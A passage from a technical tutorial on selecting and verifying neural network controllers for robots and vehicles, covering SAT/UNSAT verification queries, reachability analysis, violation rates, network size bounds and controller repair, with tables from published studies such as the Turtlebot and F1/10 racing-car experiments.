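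Unlike COOL-MC, these methods must analyse the network's internals, so its size directly affects how hard the analysis is. According to the 2024 study of stochastic policies, Bacci and Parker's methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. Their 2022 method for randomised policies uses mixed-integer programming, which typically represents the two cases of each ReLU unit with a yes-or-no variable. In the invented project, two layers of 16 units would need up to 32 such variables per region, and three layers of 128 would need up to 384.

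Upper bounds are a poor way to rank architectures because some may be looser than others. If a small network has a bound of 0.8% and a large one has a bound of 2%, the large network could still be safer. Only the small network has been shown to meet the 1% limit, and that may be all the engineer needs to know. To find out which network collides less often, the engineer would still have to simulate both.

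## Ruling out candidates with neural network verification

A model with 1,000 states includes at most 1,000 different inputs to the network, but a real distance sensor can return any number in its range. The engineer therefore needs neural network verification to cover every possible reading. If verification finds a bad decision, the engineer can drop the candidate or examine it more closely.

### A query worked by hand

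In a verification query, the verifier checks whether any input in a region makes the network produce a forbidden output. The result is SAT (satisfiable) if the verifier finds such an input, called a counterexample, and UNSAT if it proves that none exists, so SAT is the bad result. If the verifier runs out of time, the engineer learns nothing about the policy.

Consider a robot with two distance sensors. One measures the distance x to the nearest obstacle ahead and the other the distance y to the nearest obstacle on the left, both in meters and up to 1. The network has two hidden ReLU units:

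h₁ = ReLU(2x − y)

h₂ = ReLU(x − y + 0.3)

The score for "forward" is h₁ and the score for "turn" is h₂ + 0.05. The engineer wants to know whether the robot could drive forward when an obstacle is within 0.2 m. The region is therefore every x from 0 to 0.2 and every y from 0 to 1, and the forbidden output is a "forward" score at least as high as the "turn" score.

In this region, calculating with ranges puts the "forward" score between 0 and 0.4 and the "turn" score between 0.05 and 0.55. These ranges overlap, so "forward" might win. But the calculation does not account for both scores depending on the same x and y, so the overlap does not show whether "forward" can actually win.

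An exact verifier can treat active ReLU units, which pass their sum on unchanged, separately from inactive ones, which output zero. Two units give four cases, and in each of them the network is a simple linear formula:

| h₁ | h₂ | "Forward" score minus "turn" score | Can "forward" win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x − 0.35 | No, the difference is at most −0.15 |
| Active | Inactive | 2x − y − 0.05 | No, this case needs x to be at least 0.3 |
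| Inactive | Active | y − x − 0.35 | No, the difference is at most −0.05 |
| Inactive | Inactive | −0.05 | No |

In the second case, the first unit is active, so y is at most 2x, and the second is inactive, so y is at least x + 0.3. Both conditions can hold only if x is at least 0.3, which is outside the region. The result is UNSAT, so the robot always turns.

If the engineer extends the region to x = 0.4, the verifier finds a counterexample in the first case. With x = 0.4 and y = 0, "forward" scores 0.8 and "turn" scores 0.75. Repeating the query with other limits shows that the robot never drives forward when an obstacle is closer than 0.35 m.

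Larger networks have too many cases to check one by one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes how the Reluplex algorithm reduces the work by delaying the splits as long as possible. Some units never need splitting. For example, if y is at least 0.5 in the first region, 2x − y is always negative, so h₁ is always inactive. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that, in tests on a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft, the algorithm handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

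### Choosing among 780 robot controllers

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest published example of using a verifier to choose among learned controllers. The controllers are neural networks trained to drive a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot, to a target without a map. Each network receives seven laser distance readings, spaced 30 degrees apart, and the target's direction and distance. It can move the robot forward 5 cm or turn it 30 degrees left or right.

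Every network had two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units, so the study compares policies, not architectures. Earlier work on the same task had used 64 units per layer. Amir and colleagues chose 16 because the smaller networks were about as accurate and faster to verify, but they did not run their queries on the 64-unit networks.

The candidates were 780 policies trained with PPO, Reinforce (an older method that, like PPO, adjusts action probabilities directly) or DDQN (a variant of DQN). There were 260 per algorithm, with five checkpoints from each of 52 seeds. All had reached the target in at least 96% of their attempts during training, so their success rates gave little reason to prefer one over another.

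Three of the six queries were about collisions. An obstacle is within 18.5 cm, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, and every other sensor shows at least 20 cm of free space. The forbidden output is "forward". The other three queries looked for endless turning on the spot, either alternating between right and left or going round in full circles. The table shows how many of the 260 policies from each algorithm had a counterexample:

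| Query | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circle to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full circle to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Only 28 of the 780 policies passed all three collision queries, 24 from PPO and four from Reinforce. The loop queries removed another 26, which left two PPO policies.

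To choose between these two policies, Amir and colleagues measured how cautious each one was. They used the same kind of search as in the two-sensor example to find the shortest distance to an obstacle at which each policy could still drive forward. This distance was about 0.42 m for one policy and 0.88 m for the other. The first can take shorter routes, and the second may fail to reach a target close to an obstacle.

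The collision queries usually took seconds, the alternating-turn queries minutes, and the full-circle queries hours. About 29% of the full-circle queries reached the 12-hour limit without a result. More than half of DDQN's had no result, so its true number of failures could be much higher than the table shows.

The collision results are also weaker than they look. Amir and colleagues counted a counterexample only if the forbidden action's score beat the others by a set margin. For the collision queries, they set the margin for each algorithm at the 75th percentile of the gap between the best and second-best scores in ordinary runs. A policy could therefore choose "forward" when facing an obstacle, with a score gap typical of its ordinary decisions, and still pass. An engineer who needs a proof that the robot never does this has to set the margin to zero.

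The same study compared verification with a gradient attack, which is a faster way to look for bad inputs. The attack starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most favors the forbidden output. It can find a counterexample but can never prove that there is none. In the collision queries it found these numbers:

| Algorithm | Found by gradient attack | Found by verification |
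|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 |
| PPO | 345 | 600 |
| Total | 1,421 | 2,126 |

The attack missed a third of the counterexamples. It found far fewer for DDQN than for Reinforce, which makes DDQN look much safer, although the verifier found almost the same number for both. The attack started only from the center of each region, so it might have found more with additional starting points.

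Amir and colleagues also ran some rejected policies on a real Turtlebot and confirmed that they collided or got stuck in loops as the verifier had predicted. They do not report how often this happened in ordinary driving. A policy with a counterexample may collide in a tenth of its runs or almost never, and the engineer would need statistical model checking to find out which.

A policy that passes a query at one checkpoint may fail it at a later one. For full-circle queries, Amir and colleagues found 21 such cases among checkpoints from the same seed with DDQN, ten with Reinforce and one with PPO. The engineer should therefore run the queries on the exact checkpoint that will go into the vehicle.

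Such a strict filter is a problem for small projects. If the 60 policies in the invented project passed at the same rate as in the robot study, 2 in 780, the chance that any of them passed would be only about one in seven. The engineer also couldn't compare 12 architectures if nearly all of them had no passing policy. Comparing results query by query would be more informative, since about a quarter of the PPO policies passed each collision query.

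### Queries over several steps

A robot can't get stuck in a loop with a single decision, so the loop queries have to cover several decisions. The standard method for two steps is to give the verifier one large network made of two copies of the original. Constraints connect the second copy's inputs to the first copy's inputs and output.

These constraints are simple for the Turtlebot because the angle between its sensors equals its turning angle. After a turn, six of the seven readings are old ones shifted by one place, and one is new. If the policy turns right and then left, the robot is back where it started, and a deterministic policy will repeat the two turns forever. A full circle takes 12 copies of the network, with 384 ReLU units in total, which helps explain the long running times.

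*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) turns this method into a general tool called whiRL. The user supplies the network, the possible starting states, a rule for which states can follow which, and a definition of good or bad states. The tool builds a query with k copies of the network and passes it to Marabou, the verifier that the robot study also used. This is called bounded model checking because it can only find violations that occur within k steps.

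One of their test cases was Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its 30 inputs are three statistics about each of its last ten changes of speed. The original network used tanh, which Marabou did not support at the time, so Eliyahu and colleagues changed that part of the architecture to ReLU and retrained the network. The new network earned a similar reward.

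With only two copies, whiRL found that Aurora could keep slowing down under excellent network conditions until it reached the minimum speed and stayed there. For loops of up to eight steps, the tool found no violation of another requirement, that Aurora must eventually slow down if it keeps losing a lot of data. The queries took seconds for up to three steps, hours for seven or eight, and more than the 24-hour limit for nine.

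A later version of the tool, described in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021), can prove such a requirement for runs of any length by using k-induction. The verifier searches for any k steps in a row without the required decision, starting from any state, instead of searching for a loop. If no such sequence exists, the controller must make that decision at least once in every k steps. For the requirement to slow down under poor conditions, k = 5 was enough, and the proof took about 4.5 hours.

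Amir, Schapira and Katz also report a proof that Aurora eventually speeds up under excellent conditions. This conflicts with the counterexample in the earlier paper, unless the network or the exact requirement differed.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to choosing a controller. They trained several Aurora networks to about the same reward as the original, then searched for conditions that would make each one fail to slow down. With data loss measured as the ratio of data sent to data received, some networks failed only when the worst loss in their recent history was at least twice the mildest. Others failed once losses passed a fixed level.

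### Following the network and the vehicle together

Copying the network works well if simple constraints describe how the inputs change from one step to the next, but the motion of a car is more complicated. Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states and calculates a new set that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to calculate these sets by treating the network and the equations of motion as a single function and bounding its output. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the number of steps calculated.

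The main difficulty is that the sets are usually larger than necessary. Suppose a robot is d meters from a wall and moves ReLU(d − 0.3)/2 meters towards it in each step. It slows down as it approaches and never gets closer than 0.3 m. If it starts between 0.5 and 1 m from the wall, its first move is between 0.1 and 0.35 m. A simple range calculation subtracts the longest move from the shortest distance, and the shortest move from the longest distance, and gives a new range of 0.15 to 0.9 m. The true range is 0.4 to 0.65 m, because the robot makes its longest move only when it is farthest away. After the second step, the calculated range extends to −0.15 m, so it includes a collision that can't happen.

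Dividing the starting range into five pieces and analyzing each one separately delays this false alarm until the fifth step. Tracking how the move depends on the distance works better. The new distance can then be written as d/2 + 0.15, which gives the exact range.

This formula also leads to a proof that holds for any number of steps. A robot that starts between 0.3 and 1 m from the wall is between 0.3 and 0.65 m away one step later. The new range lies inside the old one, so the robot can never leave the old range.

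*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) calls a controller "certified safe" up to a time limit if the calculated sets avoid every unsafe state until then. If the sets also stop growing, the certificate has no time limit. The paper points out that a controller that fails to get a certificate may still be safe, because the calculated sets may have been too large.

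The same calculation can show that a controller meets its requirements. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines two requirements for such systems: every run must avoid the unsafe states, and every run must reach the goal.

### The racing-car study

In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues also used reachability analysis in a direct comparison of network sizes. They trained controllers for the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car, then verified them and drove them on the real car. Each network steers the car along a hallway and around a right-angled corner using laser distance readings, called LiDAR rays.

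All the networks had two hidden layers of either 64 or 128 units each. They used tanh because Verisig, the verification tool, accepts only smooth activation functions. The training algorithms were DDPG and TD3, a later version of DDPG that is meant to be more stable. Ivanov and colleagues trained three controllers that take 21 rays as input for each combination of size and algorithm.

The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip, drives for seven seconds and must stay at least 0.3 m from the walls. Ivanov and colleagues divided the strip into 0.5 cm pieces and analyzed each separately to keep the calculated sets small. If that failed, they tried 0.2 cm pieces and then 0.1 cm pieces.

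They then drove each controller ten times in a real hallway with most of its reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them uncovered. A reflected ray makes it look as if there were no wall in that direction. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Algorithm | Units per layer | Controllers verified | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
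| DDPG | 128 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3 | 128 | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

Verisig verified five of the six smaller networks and two of the six larger ones. One of the larger networks failed only because the software crashed. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 24% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that smaller networks are easier to verify. Among the TD3 controllers that passed, the larger networks did not take longer to verify. Verisig spent most of its computing time on the car and its sensors, and only about a tenth on the network.

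The number of inputs was a clearer obstacle. With 41 rays as inputs, Verisig verified 98 of the 100 pieces for a network with 64 units per layer but did not finish for one with 128. With 61 rays, it finished for neither network, and the car's real sensor has 1,081.

Network size hardly mattered in the real hallway. With the surfaces uncovered, networks with 64 units per layer were safe in 37 of 60 runs, compared with 39 of 60 for networks with 128 units. The training algorithm mattered much more. Networks trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and those trained with DDPG were safe in 22 of 60.

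Ivanov and colleagues' results do not support using verification to choose between these controllers, although they conclude that it was strongly correlated with safe behavior when the surfaces were covered. In the covered hallway, the seven verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%), and the five others in 45 of 50 (90%). In the uncovered hallway, the two verified DDPG controllers were safe in 2 of 20 runs, while the unverified one of the same size was safe in 8 of 10. The proofs could still be correct, since they apply to a model without reflections. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats these reflections as adversarial noise.

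How difficult a controller was to verify was a better guide to its safety in the runs than whether it passed. All five verified TD3 controllers passed with 0.5 cm pieces, and each was safe in 9 of 10 uncovered runs. The two verified DDPG controllers needed 0.2 cm pieces. One was safe in none of its 10 runs and the other in two. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a controller that needs smaller pieces may be more sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The training algorithm could also explain the difference, because no DDPG controller passed with the larger pieces.

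Simulated runs with a sensor fault gave a ranking similar to the one from the uncovered hallway. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the corner in simulation, four of the controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. In the uncovered hallway, the same four were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. The evidence is weak because it covers only four controllers, but it suggests that an engineer who knows how the sensor fails should include those failures in the simulated runs.

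### Counterexamples the controller never meets

The main objection to rejecting a policy because of a counterexample is that the controller may never encounter that input. For example, the two-sensor robot can drive forward when one obstacle is 0.4 m ahead and another is touching its left side. But if it always keeps its distance from obstacles on its left, this flaw will never cause a collision.

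Amir and colleagues argue that their robot can meet any combination of sensor readings because it has no map and could be in any arena. That makes the readings physically possible, but the policy also affects which ones occur. A robot whose policy always turns it away half a meter from an obstacle will not get within 18.5 cm of one by itself, although someone could still put a box in front of it. The engineer should probably count a counterexample with an obstacle that close if the robot works among people, but it may be irrelevant for a vehicle on a fixed map.

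Approximations in the query can also produce false counterexamples. Eliyahu and colleagues let the user specify more transitions than the real system has when an exact description is too complicated. A proof is still valid, but a counterexample may include a step that the real system can't take. With k-induction, a counterexample may begin in a state that no run ever reaches, and the verifier then has to try a larger k.

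One response is to restrict the region to states that the controller can reach. The region must contain every reachable state for the result to remain a proof about the whole system, and reachability analysis can provide such a region. Collecting states from a few thousand simulated runs is easier, but the runs may miss a rare state in which the network fails.

The region should also leave out states in which no command is safe. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car already moving too fast to stop before an obstacle. Every policy fails a query on such a state, even though the mistake happened several steps earlier. Amir and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring free space in the other directions, so that the robot could always turn away.

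Another response is to measure how much of the region is bad. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) proposes comparing models with similar rewards by their violation rate, the percentage of the input region that leads to a forbidden output. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measure this rate with ProVe, a tool that divides the region into pieces and calculates the range of each output in each piece. If the ranges overlap, it divides the piece again. Adding up the bad pieces gives the violation rate. For the two-sensor robot and obstacles up to 0.4 m ahead, the rate is 8.75%.

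The violation rate can distinguish between policies that would all fail a yes-or-no query. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction in Autonomous Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (2021) reports an average violation rate of 27% for policies trained without a collision penalty and about 3% for those trained with one.

The violation rate gives every input in the region the same weight, so it is not a probability of failure. A policy with a rate of 1% could be more dangerous than one with 8.75% if the inputs that cause its violations come up in every run. Corsi and colleagues found that such inputs can be concentrated in small parts of the input space, where ordinary testing is unlikely to find them, and that even a few can greatly reduce safety. They therefore also calculate the rate separately for different parts of the region. The surgery study shows the states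 that cause violations alongside the states the policy visited in 1,000 normal episodes.

After the verifier identifies the bad pieces of the region, an engineer can use statistical model checking to estimate how often simulated runs enter them. As with collisions, 299 new runs that never enter them are enough to support a limit of 1% on the probability of entering. If some runs do enter, starting more simulations from those states shows whether the bad decision leads to a collision or the policy recovers in the next step.

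In the invented project, the engineer could use these counts to decide which candidates to reject. The engineer should reject a policy that enters a bad piece in one run out of five and usually collides there. If no run comes near another policy's counterexample, that policy could still be the safest of the 60, so the engineer should keep it in the comparison and simulate it for longer.

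## Restricting the search to networks that are large enough and can be verified

Every rejected policy uses up a training run, so an engineer would like to exclude unsuitable architectures before training. A network must be large enough to represent a good controller, and if the project needs a proof, a verifier must also be able to finish analyzing it. These conditions set a lower and an upper limit on size in theory, but the known formula for a sufficient size gives a far larger network than most tasks need, and verification time can depend more on the training method than on the number of units.

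### A size that is sure to be enough

*Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) gives a formula for a network size that is always sufficient. The formula applies to systems with continuous states and commands, so it does not cover a vehicle that moves from cell to cell. A suitable example is a robot on a straight track 10 m long, with a controller that reads the robot's position and sets its velocity.

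The formula assumes that a good controller exists, although the engineer does not have to know what it is. This controller must still meet the requirement if something shifts the robot by up to δ every τ seconds. It must also keep the robot on the track, and if the robot starts within δ of an end, it must be more than δ from that end after τ seconds.

The engineer also needs three limits. K_cont is the most the good controller's command can change per unit of change in the state. K_x and K_u are the most the system's rate of change can vary per unit of change in the state and in the command, respectively. Suppose δ is 0.1 m and τ is 0.5 s. If moving the robot by 1 m changes the command by at most 1 m/s, K_cont is 1. The robot's velocity equals the command, so K_x is 0 and K_u is 1.

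The calculation begins with μ, the largest permitted difference between the network's command and the good controller's. A wrong command displaces the robot, and the displacement changes later commands, so the error can grow exponentially. The condition is

K_u × μ × τ × e^((K_x + 2K_u K_cont)τ) < δ

For the robot, μ must be below 0.074 m/s.

The next step is to place points along the track at equal distances η. The network copies the good controller's command at each point and connects the points with straight lines. Its error stays within μ if

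η ≤ μ / (3K_cont)

which is about 2.45 cm here. The last step is to count the linear pieces. With n state variables, and L as the widest range of any of them, a sufficient number is

N = n! × ⌈L/η + 2⌉ⁿ

where the brackets mean rounding up. The track needs 410 pieces. The factor n! appears because a linear function of two variables is a plane, and three points determine a plane. Each grid square therefore has to be cut into two triangles, and the corresponding number in n dimensions is n!.

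Ferlez and Shoukry then use a ReLU network design that can represent any continuous function with up to N linear pieces. It computes N linear functions, takes the minimum within groups of them, and takes the maximum of those minimums.

Raising the safety margin δ to 0.2 m lowers the number of pieces the track needs to 206. But each additional state variable greatly increases the number. With the original margin and the same constants, a robot on a 10 m by 10 m floor would need 336,200 pieces for each of its two commands, and a system with four state variables would need about 680 billion. These numbers are too low because the published condition contains 2K_cont, while the network in the proof can be up to three times as steep as the good controller. With 3K_cont, the track needs 675 pieces instead of 410, and the system with four state variables needs about 5 trillion instead of 680 billion.

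Most tasks need much less. On the track, it might be enough to drive towards the middle at 0.1 m/s for every meter of distance from it. That controller is a single linear piece, which a network with one hidden unit can represent. The formula gives 410 because it has to cover every controller that fits the assumptions, so an engineer can't use it to reject a small architecture.

A network of the recommended size may also fail to learn the task. Ferlez and Shoukry prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't prove that training will find them. Their proof builds the network by copying the good controller at every grid point, which the engineer can't do without having that controller.

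### Why verification can take so long

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) note in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but no known algorithm can always find one, or prove that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the network's size.

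Verification is difficult because ReLU units can act as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is 0 when both are 0 and 1 otherwise, which computes "x or y", and 1 − x computes "not x". A network built from such units can check a proposed solution to any logic puzzle, with some extra units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that finds an input the network accepts has therefore solved the puzzle.

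Analyzing the network and the vehicle together can be even harder. Kresse and colleagues point out that for sufficiently general systems with both continuous motion and sudden switches, no algorithm can always decide whether the system reaches an unsafe state.

These results describe the worst case, and most networks are easier to verify. Suppose the vehicle in the invented project had continuous inputs, so that the engineer could not check all 1,000 states. The smallest of the 12 architectures has 16 hidden units, which allow 2¹⁶ (65,536) combinations of active and inactive units. The largest has 384 hidden units, which allow 2³⁸⁴ combinations, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵.

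Most of these combinations can't occur. Each unit in the first layer switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary in the input space. With four inputs, 16 such boundaries create at most 2,517 regions. Applying the same reasoning layer by layer gives at most about 10²¹ regions for the network with 384 units. This is still too many to check individually, but a query usually covers only a small part of the input space. If a range calculation shows that all but 20 of the 384 units never switch there, about a million combinations remain.

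Verifiers can also avoid splitting the undecided units. If the sum z entering a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 1, its output is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2. Replacing the unit with these two straight-line limits makes the calculation fast but less precise. CROWN, which Chaudhury and colleagues use, works this way. An exact verifier splits a unit into its two cases only when the limits are too loose to answer the query.

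The amount of computation therefore depends heavily on how many units stay undecided, which varies with the weights and the size of the input region. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) found that results could differ significantly between networks for the same task that differed only in their weights. Testing the verifier on one seed of an architecture may therefore mislead an engineer about the others.

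The activation function also affects how hard a network is to verify. A tanh unit follows a curve, so no finite list of linear cases describes it exactly. The verifier must enclose the curve between simpler functions and split the input region wherever the enclosure is too loose. Longer runs make verification harder for every type of network.

### What a current tool can finish

Developers of tools for following a network and a physical system together compare them every year on a shared set of tasks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools worked on 12 tasks. These are some of the results for one of them, CORA:

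| Task | Hidden layers | Control steps | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 20 units | 50 | Proved | 3.2 s |
| Unicycle | 1 of 500 units | 50 | Proved | 8.0 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 3 of 64 units | 30 | Proved | 5.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 of 64 units | 50 | Proved | 33.4 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 2 of 64 units | 30 | Proved | 411.6 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 of 64 units | 30 | Proved | 2.3 s |
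| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 units | 40 | Undecided | 95.0 s |

The number of units in a network is a poor predictor of verification time. CORA took eight seconds to verify a network with 500 units and almost seven minutes for one with 128. The quadrotor took about six times as long as the rigid body, although their networks had hidden layers of the same size. This is probably in part because the quadrotor has 12 state variables instead of six and runs for more steps. On the docking task, the simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set of reachable states grew too large to be useful.

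The tasks differ in many ways, and the developers tuned CORA's settings for each one, so the table can't isolate the effect of network size. Several networks also learned by imitating an existing controller rather than by reinforcement learning. Still, an engineer has no reason to exclude the largest of the 12 architectures just because it has 384 units.

### Training for easier verification

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but CORA verified one 181 times faster. The one that took longer was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and CORA could verify it only by repeatedly splitting the problem into smaller parts. For the other, each training update used a set of nearby states instead of individual states, which made the network less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Sasaki and colleagues do not report either controller's reward, and they compare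 only one controller of each kind, so chance variation between training runs may explain some of the difference in verification time.

Chaudhury and colleagues include verification in the training. After each update, CROWN calculates the sets of states that the system can reach. The training program penalizes sets that are far from the goal, overlap an obstacle or have a large volume. Because the sets change smoothly with the network's weights, the training program can calculate how to adjust the weights to reduce the penalties.

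A test of the volume penalty compared two controllers for a simulated unicycle, one trained with a penalty weight of 4 and the other with 0.05. They behaved almost identically in simulation, but the calculated sets were much tighter for the controller with the stronger penalty. A fast verifier could therefore prove more about that controller, with no visible loss in its performance.

Choosing the smallest network can make safety harder to prove, as another of their tests shows. A linear controller with no hidden units reached the goal, and its simulated runs avoided both obstacles, but its calculated sets touched one of them. With hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 units, the sets avoided both, because training had more freedom to shape the larger network's behavior.

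The method has not been shown to work on large networks. The largest in the published experiments had 96 hidden units and controlled a simplified quadrotor for 20 steps. Training also requires equations for the system's motion and uses no reward from the environment, so the experiments can't show how much reward an ordinary reinforcement learning controller would lose. The penalties only encourage safe behavior, so the engineer still has to verify the finished network.

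### Architectures designed for verification

Tian and colleagues changed the architecture so that the verifier does not have to analyze the hidden layers at all. Their design divides the state space into boxes. The hidden layers receive only the limits of the current box and return the coefficients of a linear rule, which then calculates the command from the exact state. In one example with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, the rule for the box where both are between 0 and 2 is approximately

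command = −0.295 − 1.902x₁ − 1.944x₂

After training, the engineer runs the network once for each box and saves the rule. The verifier uses the saved rules, so a network with 384 hidden units is no harder to verify than one with 16 if both use the same boxes. Tian and colleagues report rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks and verification up to 438 times faster. On a task with 12 state variables, they could verify up to seven times as many steps as existing tools could.

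The number of boxes becomes the new limit, because dividing each variable's range in two gives four boxes for two variables but 4,096 for 12. The command can also jump at the edge of a box. In the same example, it changes from −2.07 to −2.24 where x₁ crosses 0 and x₂ is 1. If a calculated set lies across such an edge, the verifier has to apply both rules.

Kresse and colleagues use controllers that keep the command constant within each box. These differentiable weightless controllers compare every input with a list of thresholds and pass the yes-or-no results through small lookup tables. The whole controller is a logic circuit, although gradient descent can still train it. The verifier can look up the exact command for each box and only has to approximate the system's motion.

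On a version of the docking task, Kresse and colleagues compared three of these controllers with the tanh network that CORA could not verify. The verification program could also repair controllers that failed, so the table includes the number of boxes it changed:

| Controller | Safe runs before repair | Reward before | Reward after | Boxes changed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | 100% | 3.096 | No repair | None | Not verified |
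| Logic circuit 1 | 100% | 3.066 | 3.066 | 5 | 15 min |
| Logic circuit 2 | 100% | 2.994 | 2.994 | 0 | 23 min |
| Logic circuit 3 | 75.9% | 3.003 | 3.060 | 3,309 | 65 min |

Before repair, the logic circuits earned between 1% and 3% less reward than the tanh network. For circuit 2, the gap was larger than the reported variation in either controller's reward. But all three circuits ended with a proof that covered a larger starting region than the competition's, and more than 850 steps instead of 40. The comparison does not show how much of this gain came from the controller design, because the researchers also used a different verification program.

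### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining a controller that fails verification may introduce new faults elsewhere. The repair program, ReachECO, changes only selected boxes. It calculates the reachable sets step by step until one leads to an unsafe state, then searches for another command that would keep the system safe from there. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches again, since the mistake may have happened earlier.

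Two repairs may require different commands in the same box. The program therefore collects all the safe alternatives and searches for one command per box that satisfies every repair, staying close to the original controller where it can. It then recalculates the reachable sets, because the new commands may lead to new states. Kresse and colleagues prove that the program always stops and that any controller it returns as repaired is safe in the model for the verified period. But it may stop without finding a repair.

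On a cruise-control task, the program repaired all five controllers, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Verification and repair took 19 seconds on average when the program was given only a definition of a collision and tried full braking as the alternative command. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues trained ReLU controllers for another 200,000 steps with a method that rewards safe behavior. None of these controllers became safe in every simulated run, and some lost much of their reward.

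A different retraining method, which used the verifier's counterexamples, did produce ReLU controllers with proofs, but it took 29 minutes on average. ReachECO took two seconds for its own controllers when it had the same advance information about which states make a collision unavoidable.

All the tests involved systems with few state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when the program has to go back many steps. The repair also depends on the boxes, so the engineer has to choose a suitable architecture before training. The program could not repair the 60 ReLU policies in the invented project. A repaired controller is a new policy, so the earlier estimate of its collision probability no longer applies and the engineer has to simulate it again.

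### A verifiable network or the best performer

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that has made learned robot controllers useful also seems to limit how much confidence people can have in them. An engineer can respond by accepting only networks that a verifier can handle, or by keeping the best-performing network and relying on simulated runs.

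The case for a verifiable network is strongest when rare failures matter and the loss of performance is small. In another experiment by Kresse and colleagues, a simulated car had no unsafe runs in 1,000, which supports a failure probability of at most 0.3% at 95% confidence. Yet the calculated sets reached an unsafe state after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 boxes in 42 seconds, after which the controller passed. Some of those boxes almost never came up in the simulated runs, so the engineer could not tell whether they contained rare failures or the calculated sets were too large, but the repair was quick enough to be worthwhile either way.

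A verifiable network is less attractive if the requirement is a probability. In the invented project, the steering can fail at every step. A tool that checks every possible sequence of failures will find a collision for any policy that moves, because the vehicle could keep going straight until it hits a wall, so it can't show that collisions happen in at most 1% of runs. Statistical model checking can show this, and it works equally well for networks with 16 or 384 units. Excluding the larger networks could also remove the architecture that learns the task most reliably.

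For this project, the engineer should keep all 12 architectures and use ease of verification only to choose between policies that meet the 1% limit. If one policy collides in 0.4% of runs and a more easily verified one in 0.6%, the second may be the better choice, because a verifier can also check its response to faulty sensor readings. If the more easily verified policy collides in 1.4% of runs, the engineer should reject it, whatever a verifier can prove about its individual decisions.

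If a project needs a proof that covers every starting state, the engineer should plan for it before training. The engineer could first try a training method that keeps the calculated sets small, then a box-based design if that is not enough. Shrinking an ordinary network is a less promising first step because a small network can still be hard to verify and may perform worse.

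## What the chosen controller is and is not guaranteed to do

Suppose the winner of the invented project is a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, from the third seed and the checkpoint at 80,000 episodes. The engineer simulates 10,000 fresh runs, and 50 of them end in a collision. With a Clopper–Pearson interval, the result in full is:

At 95% confidence, the chosen controller collides within 100 steps with a probability of at most 0.66%. This bound is for this one set of weights, running without exploration in this version of the simulator. The vehicle starts at rest in one of the 200 free cells, chosen with equal probability. While it is moving, each steering command fails with probability 0.1, independently of earlier failures.

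The 0.66% applies to a single run. A vehicle that collides in 0.5% of runs has a 39% chance of at least one collision in 100 runs.

If any condition in the statement changes, the 0.66% may no longer hold.

### Errors in the model

The simulator's probabilities are never exactly right. Let η be the largest error in any state, measured as total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the steering fails 10.1% of the time instead of the simulator's 10%, η is 0.001.

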